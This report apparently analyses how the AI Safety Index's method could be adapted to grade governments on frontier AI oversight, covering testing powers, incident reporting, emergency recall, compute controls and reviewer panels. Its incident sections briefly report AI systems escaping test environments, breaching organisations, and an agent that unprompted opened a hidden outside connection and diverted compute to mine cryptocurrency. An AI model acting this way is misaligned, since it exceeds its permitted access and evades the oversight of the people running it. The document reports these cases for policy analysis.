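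In the safety frameworks domain, the code closely matches the indicator on identifying risks. Signatories must follow a set process to compile a list of risks, which must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. American states are also moving toward requiring safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish them. Its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three laws that FLI uses.

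The existential safety domain fits existing law much less well. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it highlights existential risk strategy because planning ahead for such risks is now urgent, and it notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. The code includes loss of control on its compulsory list, but it requires a company to assess whether a particular model could escape control, while FLI wants a plan for the whole project of building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A company could pass every assessment and still have no plan for what to do if a model failed.

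The sheets list no EU or American match for any of the nine current harms indicators, but relevant law may still exist. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves, deepfakes have needed a label, and AI-generated content has needed machine-readable marks. FLI has an indicator on watermarking, yet its sheet cites only Chinese rules. The sheets are a good starting point for rating governments, but a rater would have to check the law independently before recording a gap.

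### Independent testing and audit

The EU has the broadest legal powers over testing. The AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign the code, a voluntary way to show compliance. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Mistral signed the code, but as of June 2026, before enforcement began, FLI had found no public mention of external testing for its flagship model.

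Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

The AI Office began using these powers within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed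 that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, though it doesn't seem to have gone that far. Uuk describes an open letter from November 2026 that urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The letter also argued that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify their claims. The letter's supporters, who include FLI reviewer Stuart Russell, want strong enforcement, but their point about verification is hard to dispute because FLI admits to the same weakness in its own evidence. Unlike FLI, the AI Office has legal powers to overcome it.

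It is less clear whether the AI Office has the staff to do so. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office. The panel can give good advice, but testing a frontier model for several weeks requires engineers and computing power.

The US federal government has testers, but the Future of Life Institute's comparison includes no federal law that requires companies to use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers, and OpenAI told the institute that it had no financial, governance or commercial ties to the centre. The arrangement looks formally voluntary, but a company may feel pressure to agree when the government has just suspended a competitor's model. CSIS reports that the federal government has also actively opposed states' attempts to regulate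 frontier AI.

Those state laws differ in how much scrutiny they create. SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, address outside testing mainly through disclosure. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, and the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

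This is stricter than anything FLI found companies doing by choice, since none of the nine had disclosed an independent review of its safety evaluations. But the Illinois audit only covers whether a company met its legal obligations, chiefly those on its safety framework, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. An audit law therefore deserves a high grade only if someone also judges whether the framework is good enough.

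In China, companies that break rules on AI and data can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of a service, or loss of a licence. But according to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2026 grading sheet, no binding national regulation or standard explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but requires evaluation only of cyber risks. Shenzhen requires assessment of high-risk AI before use, but FLI notes that this doesn't apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

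This may understate the pressure on Chinese companies. FLI explains that they often follow draft rules and voluntary standards early, because regulators use them when judging compliance with binding law. A reviewer who counted only binding law would miss this influence, but giving full credit for drafts would reward China for rules it might never adopt.

The UK's strength is its AI Security Institute. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave the institute two versions of the model, one for cyber tests and one for tests of misaligned behaviour. In the misalignment tests, the institute could read the model's full written reasoning. OpenAI showed it prototype safeguards and internal information about how its monitoring works. Few outside testers get this much access, but the UK has no frontier AI law to guarantee it. The Future of Life Institute noted this in 2025, and the government's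 September 2026 update on AI listed no frontier AI bill.

The UK has therefore shown that it can test frontier models, but it can't require companies to cooperate. The EU can require cooperation but has not yet shown that it can test. A single grade for "testing" would hide this difference, so the power to require cooperation and the capacity to test should be separate indicators. Having an institute is not enough to satisfy either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that government-backed AI safety or security institutes have spread to more countries. However, an institute without access to unreleased models can do little more than a university laboratory.

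### Reporting serious incidents

A company does well on incident reporting if it tells the authorities what went wrong, but to do well a government must require the reports, understand them and act on them. This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error left supposedly isolated systems connected to the internet.

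The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to Uuk, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission may have wanted to check reports it already had. But if it didn't know the number of incidents months after they made headlines, the reporting duty was not working well.

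California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours. FLI's comparison again lists no federal statute. Chinese law requires companies to report incidents. The UK has no frontier AI law, and so no equivalent duty designed for frontier developers.

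How much these duties achieve depends on what counts as an incident. The Future of Life Institute describes an experimental Alibaba agent that, without being told to, probed internal networks during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. A company firewall caught this, not the research team, and the researchers described it in a paper. It apparently hurt no one, so a law that covers only actual harm would not apply, even though a government worried about loss of control would want this kind of warning.

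A Canadian case shows a different gap, because a duty that applied only to catastrophic risk would not have covered it. OpenAI employees reportedly flagged a user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. The company banned the account instead, and later said the account had not met its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. Eight months after the ban, the user killed eight people. It is hard to defend leaving the threshold entirely to the company, which has commercial reasons to set it high, though few people would want companies to report every alarming conversation.

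The table summarises both duties as of late 2026.

| | Independent testing or audit | Serious-incident reporting | Enforcement or use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office can evaluate models by law; the voluntary code adds outside evaluators | Required for the most advanced models | Information requests since August 2026 |
| US, federal | Testing by a public body, apparently voluntary | No federal statute in FLI's comparison | Tests of GPT-5.5; suspension of Fable 5 under export controls |
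| US, states | Disclosure in California, and in New York from 2027; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Required in California, and in New York from 2027 | No known case |
| China | No binding national rule on frontier risks; drafts and guidance | Required | Action on content labels and privacy |
| UK | Testing by a public body, apparently voluntary | No frontier AI law | Tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

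Enforcement is uneven even where the law is strong. FLI records active enforcement of China's labelling rules, and a Chinese state body publicly named Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more personal data than users had authorised. Both cases show that the authorities are willing to confront AI companies, but neither is much evidence of enforcement on biological weapons or loss of control. In Europe, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year. If he is right, a rating that counted only fines would understate EU enforcement.

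### Government functions that no domain covers

A company rating does not need to cover powers that only states have, so adapting the six domains would leave out some of the most important parts of a national regime.

The most urgent counterpart is the power to stop a model. Asked about OpenAI's incidents on 11 September 2026, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls recall the sharpest tool in the AI Act and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents. The United States has already stopped a model, using export controls designed for other purposes. Soares reports that American lawmakers have also proposed making developers build a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down their models when they face severe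 risks.

A good emergency power would be worded to cover training and internal use as well as products on the market. The system responsible for the Hugging Face attack was taking part in a test, and an order to withdraw a product might not stop a model that its developer is still testing. The power would also depend on how quickly the company could carry out an order. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can roll back a model worldwide, and it rolled one back in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT too flattering. A government could require every frontier developer to have this ability and to prove it in regular drills.

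Control of computing hardware is another gap. Frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips, so a government that knows who has the chips has some idea of who could build a dangerous model. Governments already influence access to computing power. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on a trade blacklist, so suppliers need a licence to sell to it and should expect a refusal. Chinese local governments offer vouchers for computing power and can withdraw them from companies that break local rules. The November open letter to EU leaders asked for the ability to verify companies' claims about their use of computing power.

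It is harder to say which of these deserves a good grade for safety. In its notice, the United States said that Z.ai was advancing China's military modernisation, so the notice's main purpose was to hold back a rival. This could reduce catastrophic risk by slowing one developer, or increase it by making China less willing to cooperate. Verifying how much computing power a company uses is easier to defend, because it would help enforce almost any rule on large training runs, including an international pause.

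International agreements are just as important, given that leading companies say they would pause only if their competitors in other countries did too. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections, and that Virkkunen is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The open letter backed a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. None of these efforts has produced a treaty yet. A fairer indicator than signed agreements or speeches would be whether a government has offered specific terms that it would accept itself, including inspections of its own companies. Counting only signed agreements would punish a willing country for the refusal of others, and counting speeches would reward posturing.

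The last government function missing from the Index is the state's own military and intelligence use of AI. The Index has an indicator for military use, but it grades only the companies that supply AI, so it does not cover the Pentagon's conduct in its dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon responded by calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American company. It ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, including any for nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency was nonetheless reported to be using Anthropic's Mythos.

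The Pentagon's side has a serious argument that a private company has no democratic mandate to decide how an army may act. Mistral's chief executive has made a similar point about the legitimacy of defence ministries. But if the state has the better claim to set the limits, reviewers should also grade the state on them. In this case the government used its power as a customer to punish a company for keeping safeguards, and an index of companies has nowhere to record that.

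Secrecy makes military use of AI difficult to grade. After a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 175 people, press reports suggested that Anthropic's model may have been involved in the targeting. The company's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. FLI's reviewers criticised Anthropic partly because of the reported link, but they had no way to grade the armed forces, which were in a far better position to know what happened. Reviewers of governments would also lack information about individual operations, but they could grade what a government is willing to put in writing, such as whether a human must authorise any nuclear launch and whether an independent body can inspect classified uses of AI.

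## The expert panel and how its judgements become grades

A small group of outside experts reads the Index's grading sheets and decides the domain grades. The Index has no formula for turning evidence into a grade, so the result depends on who the experts are and how FLI combines their opinions.

### The reviewers

Eleven people have graded companies for the Index, and four of them have served on every panel. The last column lists the public roles in their biographies that would matter if they graded governments.

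| Reviewer | Main position | Editions | Work with governments or public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Machine learning, University of Montreal | All four | Founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Tegan Maharaj | Decision sciences, HEC Montréal | All four | None listed |
| Sneha Revanur | President of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation | All four | None listed |
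| Stuart Russell | Computer science, UC Berkeley | All four | None listed |
| Jessica Newman | AI Security Initiative, UC Berkeley | 2024, both 2025 editions | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OECD and EU code of practice groups |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer science, University of Montreal | 2024 | Chairs the International AI Safety Report |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Carnegie Mellon University | 2024 | None listed |
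| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Computer science, MIT | Both 2025 editions | None listed |
| Sharon Li | Computer science, University of Wisconsin-Madison | Winter 2025, 2026 | None listed |
| Yi Zeng | AI, Renmin University of China | Winter 2025, 2026 | Founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; UN advisory body on AI |
| Robert Trager | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 2026 | Regularly advises governments |

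The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose reviewers for the first edition mainly from academia rather than industry, to reduce conflicts of interest. One of the seven reviewers, Kasirzadeh, had earlier been a visiting researcher at Google. In later editions, FLI said it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

The panel shrank to six in Summer 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that Bengio had stepped back because of other commitments and that Kasirzadeh had paused her work after a family emergency. Hadfield-Menell took Bengio's place. Li and Zeng joined for Winter 2025, bringing the panel to eight. By 2026, Newman and Hadfield-Menell had left and Trager had joined. FLI gave no reason for the two departures.

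Changes in the panel make editions harder to compare. Zeng, the first reviewer based in China, joined for the edition in which DeepSeek and Z.ai improved so much. FLI's new note on Chinese regulation may explain the rise, but a reviewer who knew the Chinese evidence well could also have found more to credit. Outsiders can't separate the two effects because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

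### How a reviewer grades a domain

FLI sends the reviewers the grading sheets and the companies' survey answers. Each reviewer grades only the domains that fit their expertise. They give every company a letter from A+ to F and can add optional comments. In Winter 2025 they had ten days to do this. FLI then averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and averages the six domain scores, giving each domain the same weight.

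The sheets contain grading scales with an absolute standard, so a company's grade should not depend on how well its competitors do. All the companies can fail, or all can get an A. This is one of the most useful features for rating governments, because if reviewers graded on a curve, the least bad government would get an A even if it had no plan for a catastrophe.

Reviewers can apply the same written standard differently because FLI lets them decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and that choice can easily change a grade. Suppose two reviewers agree on all the facts about a company's safety framework, and both give it a B for identifying risks and for analysing them, but a D for its protections and for who has authority to act. A reviewer who counts all four equally gets an average of 2.0, which is a C. A reviewer who puts 80% of the weight on protections and authority,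 in the spirit of the Summer 2025 panellist who stressed them, gets 1.4, which is a D+.

Reviewers can also bring in concerns that no indicator covers. Time reported that the first panel considered harms ranging from carbon emissions to an AI system going rogue. In Winter 2025 one reviewer criticised companies for not assessing environmental risks such as water pollution from data centres, although none of the 35 indicators covers them. This freedom may well help experts catch something important that FLI left out, but in a rating of governments on catastrophic risk, it could also let a reviewer mark a country down for its energy policy.

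The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistent grading. A sensible compromise would be to set a minimum weight for the few most important indicators and let reviewers decide how to weight the rest. In an index of governments, the power to stop a dangerous model would be an obvious indicator to give a minimum weight.

### Scores and cut-offs

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has used the same grading scale since 2024. A B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0 and a C- 1.7, with similar steps down to 0.7 for a D- and then 0 for an F. FLI calls these values grade boundaries but does not explain how it treats a score that falls between two of them. The published grades suggest that it always rounds down.

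The table shows a test of this on the Summer 2026 edition. The last two columns are this report's own calculations. One gives the average value of each company's six domain letters, and the other gives the letter closest to the company's overall score.

| Company | Overall score | Published grade | Average of domain letters | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.55 | B- |
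| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.10 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.05 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.57 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.68 | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.45 | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.12 | F |

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, a little below the company's published score of 2.66. The same gap appears for all nine companies, as one would expect if FLI averages the exact domain scores and rounds each of them down only to choose a letter.

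The 2025 editions provide a better test because FLI printed the exact score for every domain. In Summer 2025 Anthropic's domain scores were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7. Their average is 2.64, which matches the published overall score. The same calculation reproduces, to within 0.01, the overall scores of all fifteen company entries in the two 2025 editions. Rounding down also gives the right letter grade for all 90 domain scores, if DeepSeek's inconsistent grade for current harms is counted as a D-.

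Rounding to the nearest letter instead would raise six of the nine grades in 2026. Anthropic would get a B-, so FLI could no longer report that nobody had scored above C+. FLI supports its claim that inadequate safety is a global problem by pointing to one failing company each from the United States, China and Europe. Under nearest-letter rounding, only the European company, Mistral, would fail, and it would miss a D- by 0.02.

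Rounding down is still a reasonable choice. If a B- describes a standard, a company that falls just short hasn't met it. But rounding down can mislead readers who treat a change of letter as a change in conduct. OpenAI fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, and FLI's scorecard showed a downward arrow because the score had dropped below 2.3. Alibaba Cloud fell by 0.11, almost four times as much, but got no arrow because it stayed within the D- range.

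The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the running text. The C+ was probably left over from the previous edition. The two-page summary and FLI's web page both give OpenAI a C, and the passage with the C+ also gives Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, so FLI wasn't rounding to the nearest letter there. The web page also mistakenly describes a scale of whole letters only, although its scorecard uses pluses and minuses.

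The F covers a much wider range than any other grade, from 0 to just under 0.7. In Summer 2025, DeepSeek scored 0 for existential safety, OpenAI 0.67 and Google DeepMind 0.77. DeepSeek and OpenAI both got an F, while Google DeepMind got a D-. OpenAI's score was much closer to Google DeepMind's than to DeepSeek's, but a reader who saw only the letters would think OpenAI had done as badly as DeepSeek and clearly worse than Google DeepMind.

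This would be a serious weakness in a rating of governments, because many countries have only begun to prepare for catastrophic risk from AI and would probably score below 0.7. A country could appoint a competent regulator, pass an incident-reporting law and still get the same letter grade. The organisers would need to publish exact scores, announce the cut-offs in advance and perhaps divide the bottom of the scale more finely.

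### When good disclosure hides a failure

Averaging domain scores lets a strength in one domain make up for a failure in another. This example uses two invented companies and, in the last row, an invented minimum-score rule. The rule caps a company's overall score at one point above its lowest domain score.

| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | A (4.0) | C (2.0) |
| Existential safety | F (0) | C (2.0) |
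| Each of the other four domains | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Overall grade by averaging | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Overall grade with the minimum-score rule | D (1.0) | C (2.0) |

P publishes everything but has no plan for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities, while Q is less open but has a passable plan. Averaging their scores makes them look equally safe, although few people would be indifferent between them if such AI were close. The minimum-score rule gives them different grades.

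By this report's calculation, leaving out information sharing in Winter 2025 would have lowered the overall letter grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Meta, which did badly on disclosure, would have risen from sixth place to fourth. Openness is worth rewarding because outsiders can't check anything without it, but it is strange for it to count as much as all of existential safety.

Weighting the domains equally also gives indicators different weights, because some domains contain more indicators than others. If reviewers treated all the indicators within a domain alike, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up about 4.2% of the overall grade in 2026, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%. Anyone who adapts the domains for governments will therefore be deciding how much each question counts when they group questions by subject.

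The effect of a minimum-score rule depends on how strict it is. The rule in the example would change at most one letter grade in 2026, Meta's D+. A rule that gave an overall F to every company with an F in existential safety would fail six companies instead of three.

The best objection to the strict version is that the overall grade would depend entirely on the domain that is hardest to judge. A company with an F in that domain also couldn't raise its overall grade by improving its testing or its whistleblowing policy. Publishing the average next to the lowest domain grade would avoid both problems.

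The case for a minimum is stronger with governments, at least for emergency powers. A government that can't legally stop a dangerous model can't make up for that with excellent transparency reports. It would make sense to bar such a government from the top grades, whatever its average score.

### What confidential grades hide

FLI publishes some of the reviewers' comments anonymously, but not their individual grades or the number of people who graded each domain. The exact scores from 2025 give strong hints about that number, because each letter has a fixed value and an average of two grades can produce different decimals from an average of three or five.

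By this report's calculation, the simplest explanation of the Winter 2025 scores is that three people graded current harms, five graded governance and six graded existential safety. In Summer 2025, the scores for risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance could each have come from just two reviewers. A larger even number is possible, but it would then be quite a coincidence that so many of the scores could have come from two.

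If that is right, Anthropic's A- for governance in Summer 2025 came from only two panelists. The grade may have fallen to a B- in the next edition partly because three more panelists joined them and because FLI moved lobbying to another domain.

FLI seems to have seen the danger of relying on so few people. In Winter 2025 it said that each domain needed grades from at least three panellists. The 2026 report doesn't repeat this rule, and it gives domain grades only as letters, so readers can no longer make the same check. FLI may still follow the rule, but it had no good reason to stop publishing the numerical grades.

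Even with three reviewers, an average can hide a large disagreement. The Summer 2025 scores for existential safety are consistent with three reviewers having graded that domain. If so, Meta's 0.33 would mean one D and two Fs, while Anthropic's 1.0 could mean three Ds, or one B and two Fs. Three Ds would show that the reviewers agree Anthropic is poorly prepared, whereas a B and two Fs would show that they disagree about whether it is doing well or failing completely, and a reader would want to know why.

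Academics may need access to a company's models for their research, or may hope to work with its staff, so they can grade it more candidly if their names are kept confidential. Confidentiality matters more when rating governments, because a reviewer who gives an F to the state where they live could lose funding, and in some countries could face much worse.

Publishing the number of reviewers and the highest and lowest grade in each domain would show most of the disagreement without naming the reviewers. With only two or three reviewers, readers might still guess who gave which grade, which is another reason to have more reviewers.

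### Ties between the panel and FLI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its reviewers are volunteers, so they probably have no fee to lose by disagreeing with it. None of the biographies in the 2026 report lists a position at FLI, but they don't indicate whether any reviewer has received its grants, advised it or signed its open letters. In 2026 FLI asked companies about their financial and governance ties to outside testers, and it could reasonably publish the same information about its own panel.

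The panel's shared opinions are a more visible problem than money. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, and that FLI has long campaigned on the subject. Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk for the Center for AI Safety.

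Experts who have studied a danger often worry about it more, so the panel's worry doesn't make its grades wrong. It probably affects how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. A less worried panel might give Anthropic a B and Mistral a D, but it would have trouble arguing that Mistral tests its models more thoroughly than Anthropic does.

Opinions that reviewers share could also change the order in which governments rank. Some people think strict rules on frontier AI make a country safer, while others think the rules mostly slow down careful companies and help reckless ones abroad. A panel made up only of the first group might rank the EU above the United States partly because of a belief that the second group disputes. A rating of governments would need at least a few reviewers who take catastrophic risk seriously but doubt that regulation is the best answer to it.

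### Would this panel be independent of governments?

FLI chose its reviewers for their independence from AI companies, which is much less useful for rating governments. Many universities, which seemed a safe source of reviewers in 2024, are public, and governments fund much of the research even at private ones. Li, for instance, holds an award from the US National Science Foundation, a federal agency. A research grant is a weak tie, though, and excluding everyone with one would leave hardly any scientists.

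Some members have much closer ties. Krueger would be grading an institute whose research he once directed. Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and his Winter 2025 biography also listed a seat on a Chinese national committee on AI governance. Trager regularly advises governments, though his biography doesn't list which ones. If Newman had stayed, she would have been grading American and European bodies whose work she had contributed to.

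Campaigning can also create a conflict of interest. Revanur's organisation campaigns for the kind of laws the panel would grade, so as a reviewer she would be judging whether governments had taken her own organisation's advice.

The same experience makes these people valuable. Someone who has worked inside the UK's institute knows what access its testers really get, and few outsiders understand Chinese AI policy as well as Zeng. It would be better to let them explain the evidence on their own countries but leave the grading to others. Reviewers would also have to abstain from grading any government that had recently employed, paid or consulted them.

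The 2026 panel could just about manage this. Four members could grade the United States, since Russell, Li and Revanur work mainly there. Five could grade the UK, without Krueger and Trager. All seven could grade the EU if none of them has advised it, but only because no one on the panel is based there, which is a weakness. These numbers hold only if everyone grades every domain, which FLI's reviewers do not do.

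Recusal can skew a country's grade because some reviewers are harsher than others. Suppose three reviewers give every government a B, a C and a D, for an average of C. If the harshest reviewer can't grade her own country, that country's average rises to 2.5, a C+. The organisers could reduce this problem by first asking all the reviewers to grade the same few invented regimes, then adjusting for each reviewer's harshness.

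### Lawyers, administrators and emergency planners

The 2026 panel is strongest in computer science. Trager's work on institutional design and technology regulation comes closest to the expertise needed to rate governments. None of the seven biographies mentions legal training.

Computer scientists can judge whether a public institute runs good tests, but they are less likely to know whether a regulator can act on the results before a court stops it. For example, when the US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 under export controls, a technical reviewer could have assessed how dangerous the model was. An administrative lawyer would be better able to judge whether the order would survive a court challenge and whether the same power would cover a model that its developer used only internally.

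Experts in public administration would assess whether an agency can use its powers. The EU's AI Office can order corrections and restrict access to a model, but these experts would need to know how many qualified staff it can hire, how long its procedures take and who can overrule it. People who have planned for pandemics or nuclear accidents could judge a government's emergency plan, which may look complete but fail because two ministries each expect the other to act. The panel would also need specialists in the law of each rated country, since a reviewer who knows only American law could easily misjudge a Chinese standard that is officially voluntary.

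All this would make the panel considerably larger, and grading more parties would add further work. FLI's practice of matching reviewers to domains would help. A lawyer could grade legal powers and leave the technical tests to others, as long as at least three people with relevant knowledge graded each domain.

It also matters who selects the experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an advisory panel with one representative nominated by each of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, while independent experts have full discretion over the report's content. This works for a summary of the science because the report doesn't grade the governments that make the nominations. In a rating, those governments would be helping to choose the people who grade them.

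Letting FLI alone choose the reviewers would have the opposite problem, because FLI lobbies some of the governments being graded. An academic body that does not campaign could choose them instead and publish their interests. Each government could name an official to correct factual errors in its grading sheet, much as companies now answer FLI's survey, but it would have no say in who grades it.

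## Features that depend on rating a few developers

FLI rates nine companies in the same business, and some features of the Index may work only for that reason. If so, a copy of its method for governments would look like the Index but tell readers much less. The argument goes like this:

1. FLI rates few enough companies for a reviewer to read the whole file on each one.
2. The companies make the same kind of product.
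3. A public ranking of AI models shows which companies belong in the Index.
4. Researchers can run the same tests on every company's model.
5. Each company has one management that can act on its grade.
6. The grades are informative because of these five conditions.
7. States meet few of the conditions.

If so, grades for states produced in the same way would not be very informative. The weakest step in this argument is the claim that all five conditions matter. Losing the shared tests, for example, would do much less damage than losing the chance to read every file.

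### Reading every file

In 2026 FLI collected evidence on 37 indicators for each of 9 companies, or 333 items in total. The table estimates the work of rating governments on the same number of indicators. The page counts assume each government needs as much space as each company got in the Summer 2026 report, where the grading sheets fill 85 pages. The reading times allow five minutes per item, and the last column assumes three reviewers for each domain, the minimum FLI set in Winter 2025.

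| Rated parties | Items of evidence | Pages of grading sheets | Hours to read everything | Domain grades to assign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 companies | 333 | 85 | 28 | 162 |
| 4 governments | 148 | 38 | 12 | 72 |
| 40 countries | 1,480 | 378 | 123 | 720 |
| 195 countries | 7,215 | 1,842 | 601 | 3,510 |

Each member of a seven-person panel would have to assign about 23 grades for the companies, 103 for 40 countries and 501 for 195 countries. At five minutes per item, reading all the evidence on 195 countries would take one person fifteen weeks of full-time work, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. Reviewers who graded only some of the domains would read less, but five minutes is a low estimate for an item that can cover a dozen separate tests.

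Even the company Index is getting harder for its panel to read. Since Summer 2025, the number of items has grown by 44%, from 231 to 333, while the panel has grown from six people to seven. The Future of Life Institute plans to add more companies and regions.

Collecting the evidence would be harder still. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took three months to gather the 231 items for its Summer 2025 edition. At that pace, 40 countries would take about 19 months and 195 countries nearly eight years. A bigger team could work faster, but it would have to read laws in dozens of languages. FLI acknowledged that language barriers may have affected that year's assessment, which covered only two Chinese companies.

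An index of many countries therefore has to delegate. A local expert or research assistant usually answers a fixed list of questions about each country, and a formula turns the answers into a score. One advantage is that two people can answer the same questions separately, so the organisers can measure how often they agree. A formula also leaves less room for a reviewer to mark a government down because of its politics.

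Delegating narrow questions to assistants makes it harder to weigh one piece of evidence against another. In 2026, for example, Google DeepMind had shared details of its whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also noted complaints of retaliation and employee dissent over military contracts. An assistant asked only whether the company had a policy would have missed the complaints and dissent.

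The same can happen with a law that nobody enforces. If one assistant correctly recorded that a country has an incident-reporting law, and another correctly recorded that the regulator lacks staff, the formula would still give the country credit for the law.

Delegating the grading also makes a reviewer's harshness harder to detect. When the same reviewers grade all nine companies in a domain, a harsh reviewer lowers every score by about the same amount without changing the ranking. If a strict expert grades France and a lenient one grades Japan, the whole gap between the two countries' scores could come from the graders. Factual questions reduce this problem, but graders have to use judgement to decide whether an emergency plan is credible, and that credibility matters more than most of the facts an assistant could look up.

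### The same kind of product

Every company in the Index develops general-purpose AI models, so FLI can ask the same questions about one flagship model from each. In the Winter 2025 edition, for example, it compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max. Governments have nothing comparable to a flagship model, and their tasks differ much more than the companies' do. The United States has to oversee companies that build frontier models, while Kenya mainly has to protect people from systems built elsewhere.

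The companies that the AI Safety Index rates differ from one another. Some publish their model weights and others keep them secret, which changes the safeguards they can use. The Future of Life Institute conceded in 2025 that several indicators had limited applicability to Chinese companies. Its grades were still useful despite these differences, so a rating does not need its subjects to be identical.

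The best reply is to start with the duties all governments share. An AI-designed pandemic would reach countries with no AI industry, and each of them would need someone to receive the warning, take charge and tell the public. Reviewers could grade every government on these duties and ask about oversight of developers only in countries that have them.

This would make the comparison fairer but possibly less informative about AI. A country with excellent plans for earthquakes and influenza might do well even if none of its officials had thought about dangerous AI models. The shared questions would need to include some that a country can't answer from its general emergency plans, such as whom the government would call if a foreign developer lost control of a system.

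### Choosing countries without a leaderboard

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute started from Arena's ranking of AI models on 11 April. It also used Arena's historical data to see which companies had stayed near the top.

The ranking is a good starting point partly because it measures capability rather than safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported in late 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks but trailed other frontier systems on safety, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly less capable but ranked first on safety. Choosing the most capable companies therefore doesn't determine which will get good grades.

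It is harder to choose countries than developers without prejudging the result. Picking countries with an AI law or a safety institute would leave out governments that have done nothing, and those are the most important to expose. Picking the largest economies would avoid this but miss small countries with a lot of influence over AI.

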